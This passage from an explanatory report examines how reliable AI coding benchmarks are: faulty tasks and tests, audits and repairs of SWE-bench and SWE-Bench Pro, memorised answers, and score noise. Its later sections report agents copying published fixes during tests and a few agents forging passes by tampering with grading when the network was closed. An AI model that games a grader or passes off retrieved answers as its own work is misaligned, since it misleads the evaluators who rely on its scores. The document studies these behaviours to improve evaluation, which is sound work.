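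Language models now do much of this reading. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all the tasks and 14.1% of the coding tasks. When people checked 56 of these faults, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues built a similar tool for Terminal-Bench, described in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). Only 57% of the tasks it flagged were on the final list of repairs, and it missed 29% of the tasks on that list. A count of flagged tasks is therefore only a rough guide to the number of faulty ones, unless people check every flag.

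### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible, even for the best model or a skilled person.

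In about 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In about 26, they checked for features that the task description did not mention. Another seven tasks had other faults.

An example of over-strict tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers use to state what kind of value a variable should hold. The user's example code marked a parameter `a` as a string, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

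In one task, the programmer who fixed the original problem put part of the code in a new function named `get_annotation`. The hidden test file imports that function, although its name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent can fix the problem with a differently named function or with no new function. Python then stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so the working fix gets the same result as no fix.

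OpenAI's other example is from SymPy, a library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, and a user reported that the function left it out. The task description contains only that report, but the original pull request also resolved two other reports about the same function, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems, which the description didn't mention.

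Wang and colleagues' auditor also marked both of these tasks as having major faults, without seeing OpenAI's post.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but it had picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Such a sample will contain a far higher share of faulty tasks than the benchmark as a whole. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts the finding to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is still well above the 5% to 10% given on Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page.

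Some models have passed tasks of this kind, so those 82 tasks don't necessarily limit the highest possible score to 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI suspected that it had memorized details of the original projects. The best published score at the time, 80.9%, therefore doesn't show that models had solved nearly everything solvable.

The 16.4% is also a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. One would expect to find tests that are too weak among those tasks, because models pass a test that accepts almost anything, so the task never enters a sample of failures.

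Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests in *SWE-ABS*. Their software added tests for code that the existing tests didn't exercise. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches to find mistakes the tests would miss. This strengthened the tests for half of Verified's tasks. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. These results depend on the new tests being fair, since generated tests can require unstated details just as human-written ones can. Even so, a drop this large is strong evidence that some of Verified's faults raise scores.

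### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In a February post, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and in July it audited that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, software agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a vague instruction was a real problem or whether the project's conventions made the answer clear. A researcher then read the summaries and decided whether the task was broken. The researcher identified 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinions before looking at the filter's analysis. They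 identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation after five months.

The human reviewers were more likely than the agents to find several faults in one task. They also chose tests that check too little of the requested change as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

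Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, did a much smaller audit, but on a random sample of 30 tasks each from Pro and DeepSWE. It ran ten combinations of model and settings on the tasks, three times each, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and the judge may have made mistakes. Still, OpenAI's audit also found that Pro's tests were more often too strict than too lenient.

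Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish a list of the tasks it considers broken. Without that list, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, including the requirements hidden in the tests, and a separate score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

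### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report repairing 391 of the 731 public tasks and removing 89, leaving 642. The table counts each of the 480 repaired or removed tasks once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or the environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
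| The tests require something the instruction leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 changed tasks make up two-thirds of the benchmark, but not all of them were broken. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files. Many of those changes just stopped the grader from running a project's entire test suite when it needed only a few tests, which had caused timeouts and memory failures. Another 15 edits reworded instructions without fixing any fault. The categories that best match OpenAI's are unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests, which together cover 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark. That is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted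 review, but the overlap between the two sets of tasks can't be checked without OpenAI's list.

Some of the grading faults caused correct work to fail. One task in the flipt project requires a change to the program's settings, and a good patch also updates a sample settings file that the tests use. The hidden tests included their own edit to that file. When the old grader tried to apply this edit, it conflicted with the agent's version, and the grader marked the task as failed. The models Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to conflicts like this. The new grader restores such files before it adds the hidden tests.

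When an instruction was at fault, the engineers revised it to state any behaviour that the tests check, but not how the original programmer achieved it. For example, a task in the security scanner vuls involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it should use the application's folder name instead. Agents reasonably reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The revised instruction states that the `.app` ending must be removed. None of the setups that Dan and colleagues ran on the old version solved this task, but all five systems they reran on the new version did.

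The engineers checked each repair of this kind by giving the edited instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. The second engineer wrote a solution from the text alone, and the edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check works well for finding unstated requirements, because someone who has read the reference patch can't easily tell what a newcomer would miss. It is less useful for finding weak tests, since a correct solution passes those anyway. The engineers didn't write new tests to replace weak ones, so they removed nearly all the tasks that had them.

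Eleven systems then attempted the 642 tasks. Scores ranged from 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which failed only four. The repairs may not explain the whole gain over the earlier best of 80.3%, because the models are newer, 89 tasks are gone, and V2 blocks agents from the internet, where some had been finding the original fixes. But the repairs clearly account for part of it. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every setup had failed 18 of them in the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Flaws in the tasks, rather than limits in the systems, apparently accounted for a good part of the remaining room for improvement on SWE-Bench Pro.

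V2 is therefore nearly saturated at release. To separate systems better, Dan and colleagues also report results on a Hard split of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the Hard ones and Gemini only 30. The wider spread is partly due to how the split was chosen, since it consists of tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. The Hard split doesn't separate the top four systems either, and the leading two, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, are three tasks apart.

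### How a system can pass a broken task

OpenAI reported that 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro are broken and that the best pass rate was 80.3%. These figures seem at first to contradict each other, because one would expect no model to score above 70% if 30% of the tasks are broken.

A score of 80.3% means 587 passes and 144 failures out of 731. Thirty per cent of the benchmark is about 219 tasks. Even if every one of the 144 failures was on a broken task, the system must have passed the other 75 broken tasks, about a third of them. In general, if s is the score and b is the share of tasks that are broken, the share of broken tasks passed is at least

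1 − (1 − s)/b

This minimum is 28% with the 200 broken tasks from the agent-assisted review and 42% with the engineers' 249. The real share is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the system solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of them, it must have passed 126 of the 219 broken tasks, or 58%.

Weak tests are part of the explanation, since OpenAI counts a task as broken if an incomplete fix would pass its tests. Dan and colleagues describe another flipt task in which the agent has to add functions that save data to a cache and read it back. The tests checked only how the functions handled errors, so an agent could pass with a save function that does nothing and a read function that always reports failure.

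But weak tests can't be the whole explanation. By the engineers' count, the system passed at least 105 broken tasks, and weak tests were the main fault in only about 69, so at least 36 of the passes must have come from tasks with a different main fault. The agent-assisted review leads to the same conclusion, with 56 passes and 30 tasks with weak tests.

The rest must be tasks where an unfair requirement can still be met. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets a type hint, which Python programmers usually call an annotation, and an agent may well choose it by luck or by following the style of the nearby code. A model that remembers the original fix, or finds it online, can satisfy even a very odd requirement. Results from Terminal-Bench also suggest that broken tasks are seldom impossible. Buchanan and colleagues tested agents on its faulty tasks before repairing them,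 and the agents passed about 35% of their attempts.

These passes are a problem for anyone using the score, even when the code is good. Some come from lucky guesses or memorization, and the percentage doesn't show how many.

### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

A faulty benchmark can score every system too low and still rank them correctly. The error might not matter much to a buyer comparing two products, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model has reached a certain level of ability.

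Buchanan and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the best test of this so far, because they ran the same agents before and after the repairs. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 16, the instruction and the tests disagreed, and in eight, the agent or the grader could run short of memory, processing power or time. Twelve had become faulty after release because software packages or websites they depended on had changed. Some tasks had more than one fault. The repaired benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

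One of the faulty tasks was to install Windows 3.11 on an emulated computer and let other programs control its keyboard. Wang and colleagues explain that there are several normal ways to set up that control, but that the tests looked for a connection at one exact file path, which the instruction didn't give. No agent passed the task in version 2.0, but 23% of attempts succeeded after the repair. In five other tasks, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. A few repairs lowered the pass rate. In a task called overfull-hbox, a fault in the setup had left the tests with nothing to compare the output against, so they accepted wrong answers. Fixing the fault lowered the pass rate from 53% to 37%.

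When a test and its instruction disagreed, Buchanan and colleagues usually loosened the test, arguing that telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues refused to change a test to match an instruction, arguing that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Both risks are real, but their size probably depends on the task. Revealing a file path makes a task only slightly easier, while revealing the structure of a solution could remove most of the difficulty.

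Across 19 agents, the repairs changed scores by up to 12 points, but the order stayed almost the same. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n agents without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places that each agent moves. For Terminal-Bench the result was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.881 to 0.979. With 19 agents, that corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places. The largest was three places, by Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

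The agents' ranking stayed the same partly because they differed so much in ability to begin with. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the weakest agents gained nothing from the repairs, and the bottom two scored slightly lower. The faults had mainly lowered the stronger agents' scores, which made the gaps between strong and weak agents look smaller than they were.

Some simple algebra shows when this can be expected. Suppose that a share b of the tasks are faulty, and that a system passes a share p of the sound tasks and a share q of the faulty ones. Its score is then

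(1 − b)p + bq

If two systems have the same pass rate on the faulty tasks (q), the one with the higher pass rate on the sound tasks (p) always scores higher overall, but the benchmark understates its lead. With 30% of the tasks faulty, a ten-point lead on the sound tasks becomes a seven-point lead overall. If q differs, the ranking can change. With the same share of faulty tasks, system B will overtake a system A that leads by three points on the sound tasks if B scores more than seven points higher on the faulty ones. B might do so because its developer trained it on the original projects, or because its harness happens to suit a badly specified environment.

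Systems with close scores can therefore change places even when the rank correlation is high. When Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major or minor fault from SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but further down, one system rose eight places and another fell eight. Their original scores were two points apart. Removing only the tasks with major faults moved most systems by no more than two places. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests did change the top of the ranking, moving the leading agent down to fifth. Tests that are too weak may distort rankings especially badly, because they favour agents that stop at a partial fix over agents that also handle the difficult cases.

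Even when the tests have no faults, rankings can also change if the results are combined differently. Chen and Sun (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied benchmarks in which agents have to make existing code run faster. Eight submissions appear on two of these benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the official rankings disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, but under SWE-fficiency's scoring rule, a submission's ten worst results out of nearly 500 carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, so its rank depends mostly on them.

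The ranking of the top systems on a faulty benchmark becomes less reliable as models improve. Once the best systems solve nearly all the sound tasks, any large gap between their scores has to come from the faulty ones. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, such a gap could easily have depended on which unstated requirements each system happened to meet. Repairing the tasks removes that source of error but doesn't guarantee a meaningful ranking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are now too close to rank, even on sound tasks.

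## Checks for memorised and copied answers

Even when its tasks and tests are sound, a benchmark can give an agent credit for work it didn't do. The agent may have learned the answer in training. It may find the answer during the test, because most of these tasks come from public projects whose fixes are online. Or it may leave the problem unsolved and interfere with the grading. Reviewers can see a search for the answer in the log of the agent's commands, and they can usually detect interference by repeating the grading on a clean machine. Recall is harder to detect, because a remembered fix looks much like one the model worked out.

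### Recall from training

One way to test for memorised answers is to question a model about a task without giving it the task to solve. In the February 2026 post that ended its use of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI described an automated version of this test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. It gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference patch and hidden tests, and 15 turns to draw out details that GPT-5 hadn't supplied. GPT-5 could vary the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

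In one of the strong cases, the pattern that Django uses to check usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. Django therefore accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the string. GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for the task text and the patch, giving it the task's ID but no description of the problem. Gemini described the fault and reproduced the patch, including the right file and the exact line numbers. Nobody could work out the fix from the ID, although a good programmer might write the same one after reading the bug report.

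OpenAI published examples like this one, but no rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common recall is. Human experts split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, starting with the vaguest. The model couldn't see the code. After each piece, the experts checked whether the model's reply contained anything about the task that they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The first figure is probably too high, because it seems to include cases where the model only named an affected file or function. A model familiar with Django can often infer that name from half a bug report. In a study with a better control, cited in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Liang and colleagues found that models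 reproduced SWE-bench's reference patches far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

Other checks compare the agents' patches with the reference patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026) used the Jaccard index. If A is the set of lines that the agent added and B the set that the original programmer added, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score for two patches is the number of lines they share divided by the number of distinct lines across both, so an exact copy scores 1 and patches with no lines in common score 0. The average was between 0.08 and 0.11 in one group of four runs. It was three to five times higher on refactoring tasks, where agents reorganise existing code and some overlap is natural. *SWE Atlas* concluded that the agents were writing their own solutions.

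That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a single remembered detail can determine whether a model passes a task while barely changing the index. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1, which is correct.

### What recall adds to a score

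Proof that a model can recall some answers doesn't show how much recall raises its score. The model might have solved those tasks anyway, and 15 turns of prompting may bring out details that would never come up in an ordinary attempt. But even partly remembering one parameter name can turn a failure into a pass. Nobody can measure the effect directly, because that would require the same model without the memorised answers.

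As a rough substitute, Anthropic removed suspicious tasks in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorized the reference. It was instructed to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler check looked for copied comments. Anthropic dropped a task if either check flagged any attempt at it by any model. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Before the removal, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on Verified and 24 on Pro, and none of its leads shrank by more than 3.5 points.

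Anthropic concluded that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, and also pointed to similar gains on its private tests. This conclusion seems right about the gap between the two models. The evidence is weaker for the scores themselves, because an auditor that looks for copied code will miss a fix that the model remembered but wrote in its own way. Anthropic also saw signs that Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder flagged tasks. When these tasks went back into the test, the older models' pass rates fell and Mythos Preview's stayed about the same.

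Chen and colleagues instead kept the tasks and disguised the projects. Their software rewords the issue and renames the project's files, functions and classes, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reorders definitions within files and rewrites the code around the fault without changing its behaviour. With all these changes, three models' scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model lost 14.4 points, but the team had tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

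Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Applied alone, it lowered the scores of the three models tested on the full benchmark by 6.0 to 7.4 points, whereas rewording the issue lowered one model's score by 2 points and did not lower the other two. The models also needed more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps were spent searching and reading. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to fix the disguised code, though it produced the same patch both times.

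These drops may have little to do with remembered fixes. A programmer who knows Django would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, and knowledge of a popular library is useful in real work. The new names may also make the code harder for anyone to follow. To test this second possibility, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder. But the same model had lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified, and a proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

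*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeats an argument from the original SWE-bench paper that contamination matters little because issues from different years are about equally hard for models. In 2023, researchers could test this by comparing issues from before and after a model's training cutoff. Every issue in SWE-bench now predates the training cutoffs of current models, so this comparison is no longer possible for them.

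SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench restore such a group by continually collecting new issues, so evaluators can use only tasks created after a model's training data ends. In the same harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% on SWE-rebench and 46.8% on Verified. The difference of nearly 30 points isn't a measure of recall, because the new tasks may be harder. The same problem applies to Scale AI's private start-up code. However, remembered fixes can't have raised a score on a fresh or private test, so these tests show whether one model's lead over another holds up without them. Fresh tests lose this advantage when the next round of models trains on them.

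Other benchmarks, such as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and DeepSWE, avoid old fixes because people wrote their tasks from scratch. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a private test called CursorBench, based on its own engineers' sessions with the product. Jain claims in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that CursorBench separates models better than public tests do and agrees better with developers' results. Outsiders can't check this because the test is private.

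### Finding the answer during the test

OpenAI also ran its probes on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of recall. No model reproduced a complete reference patch. But an agent can also copy a fix it hasn't memorised. It can look the fix up if it has internet access, and its copy of the project may include later history that contains the fix.

Evaluators can detect copying from the agent's log and measure its effect by rerunning the test without network access. While building SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds. The 114 lost passes amount to about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

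Some of those 114 tasks might have failed on a second attempt anyway, since agents' results vary from run to run. But chance should turn about as many failures into passes as passes into failures. Dan and colleagues report that in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, a difference too large for chance to explain. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 percentage points, although this repair also hid test files that agents might have found.

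*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a mid-2026 post by Jain, reports the most detailed comparison. An auditing model read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest effort setting, on all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which attempts had passed. It judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts, mostly from the web and less often from the project's history. Cursor then removed the history and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

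Models often copy fixes that they could have written, so the share of copied answers greatly overstates how many points copying adds. This is how 63% of Opus 4.8's passes could involve a retrieved fix when its score dropped by only 14 points in the sealed setup. At 87.1%, it had passed about 637 tasks, of which about 401 involved a retrieved fix. In the sealed setup it passed about 103 fewer. Even if all of those losses were on tasks where it had copied, it still solved about three-quarters of the 401 without copying. This is close to the two-thirds in Dan and colleagues' figures.

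Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual. These are some of the pass rates.

| Model and effort setting | Open setup | Sealed setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the open setup but by 6 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress between them came from access to the answers. Composer 2.5 is level with GPT-5.4 in the open setup and nearly four points behind in the sealed one.

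Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found some independent support for this when it hid the project history and blocked GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.6 still scored slightly higher than in Anthropic's own report. The harnesses were different, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but there is no sign that copying had inflated the published score. CAIS warned that stronger models might find ways around its restrictions.

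How often agents copy also varies widely between models and setups. In early runs on SWE-bench Verified for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave agents web access. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Attempts that used the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. This 25-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much copying raised the pass rate, because agents may have looked up answers on different kinds of task from the ones they solved alone. Liu and Han discarded these runs and then enforced the offline rule through network restrictions instead of relying on the prompt.

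The two studies found very different copying rates for Claude models, so the rate isn't a fixed property of a developer's models. Jain found more attempts to copy when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Dan and colleagues' newer tests of Claude Opus 5 on V2 found a rate nearer the low end. With the network open, the model contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

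The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index because some models had copied fixes from project histories. After the switch, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. The two tests also differ in other ways, so copying may account for only part of the change.

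### Exploiting the grader

An agent can also pass by changing how its work is graded. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran the hidden tests on the machine the agent had just used, so any change the agent had made there could affect the grade, even one outside the project's code.

The defence in V2 is to grade the patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The harness saves the agent's changes to the project, applies them to a copy the agent has never touched, and runs the tests there, so changes the agent made elsewhere on its machine don't carry over. Evaluators can also compare this grade with the one from the agent's environment. If a patch passes there but fails in the fresh copy, they have reason to read the log.

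Dan and colleagues caught few false passes this way. Gemini 3.8 Flash had them on 3 of the 642 tasks, about 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5 and the open model Inkling also had some. Some of these agents had tried to download something they needed, but the network was closed to prevent copying, which seems to have prompted a few attempts at forgery. These false passes affected the scores far less than copying did.

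Cheating can affect some results much more than others. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied enormously depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, including ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, measure how readily models exploit a grader. Their rates describe how a model behaves when it has a weakness to exploit, so they can't be used to calculate how many points cheating adds to a score on an ordinary benchmark.

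A fresh copy doesn't remove a forgery inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches. Fresh copies are also hard to use for tests like Terminal-Bench, where the finished work is the state of the machine, because starting again from a clean machine would discard the work along with any tampering.

### Cheating or ordinary engineering

Looking up a public fix is harder to judge than tampering with a grader, which few people would defend. Programmers routinely look up fixes. A company running an old version of a library would be glad if an agent found and applied the official fix, and an agent in a benchmark may have had no instruction against it.

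Adams, Patankar and Martin, who evaluate models at the AI company Poolside, take this objection seriously in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. They call web search a vital skill for an agent and argue that blocking it would make the test less like the way people use these products. They also describe a Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a method of producing realistic images by following rays of light. The agent found a small path-tracing program on its author's website, similar to the solution but not identical, and drew on it. Much of engineering is relating a new problem to a similar one that someone has solved, so it would be hard to call this cheating.

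The argument against letting agents look up fixes is that the benchmark uses old bugs to represent bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Jain describes an agent working on a 2019 fault in jq, a tool for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the fault with the copy of jq on the test machine, but that copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and searched for the solution. The deduction was clever, but it would not help with a newly reported fault.

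The choice greatly affects the score. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro if looking up a fix counts as ordinary engineering, and about 32% if every retrieved fix counts as a failure. The best estimate of what it can do when there is no answer to find is 73.0%, from the sealed run. That result seems the most useful for somebody who wants to know how the model will handle new code. The 32% figure counts copied fixes as failures even though the model could have produced most of them itself, while the 87.1% applies only to bugs that someone has already fixed in public.

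Counting a copied answer as a failure is easier to justify if the agent was told not to copy. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt that forbade using online solutions to the task or copying from the project's history. In early testing, this reduced the copying but didn't end it.

A closed network is more reliable, but it removes documentation and services that programmers normally use. Jain therefore prefers tests built from non-public projects, where the agent can keep its usual tools because no fix has been published.

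## Repeated runs of the same agent

An agent that solves a task honestly, with fair hidden tests, may still fail the same task on another attempt. A rerun with the same model, harness, tasks and settings rarely gives the same score. The more scores vary between reruns, the more of a leaderboard lead could be luck.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a raw score z for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

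P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 69% and 31% at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so every run should in theory be identical.

In practice, runs still differ. Computers round the results of additions, so a total depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. A server that handles many requests together may change that order from one request to the next, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. A slow command may also finish just within a time limit on one run and exceed it on the next.

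One different word changes the text the model reads at every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example at temperature zero. The agent had to add a method to the Django class that splits long lists into pages. In two runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then the model proposed searching for the class in one run and checking Django's source code in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task. This pair of runs can't prove that the wording caused the failure, because many other differences followed. Runs normally diverge early. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median split came at the fifth token at a temperature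 of 1, and at the 56th at temperature zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% under identical settings, so a developer who ran it once before and once after a modification that had no effect could have reported a gain of over three points.

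Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation, and some standard deviations at that setting exceeded 1.5 points. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the same harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the behaviour being measured.

These three models are weaker than today's leaders, but the leaders' results also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents extend a web application through ten successive requests, reports three full runs of several closed models. The standard deviation of the grade was only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, but about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which is 25 times the gap between Sonnet's and Opus's grades.

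### The machine the agent runs on

Published scores usually come from different machines, which adds variation that reruns on one machine don't reveal. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of the benchmark's tasks were failing because of machine errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the company hosting the leaderboard's runs allowed brief overruns.

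Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments).

Preventing crashes explains little of this gain. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended amount, machine errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the agents that had crashed weren't going to solve the task anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than two points of that rise would remain unexplained. The agents were solving tasks by methods that the tighter limits had ruled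 out.

In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while a generous one also gives agents with heavier methods a chance to succeed. Either limit could be fair, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one applied.

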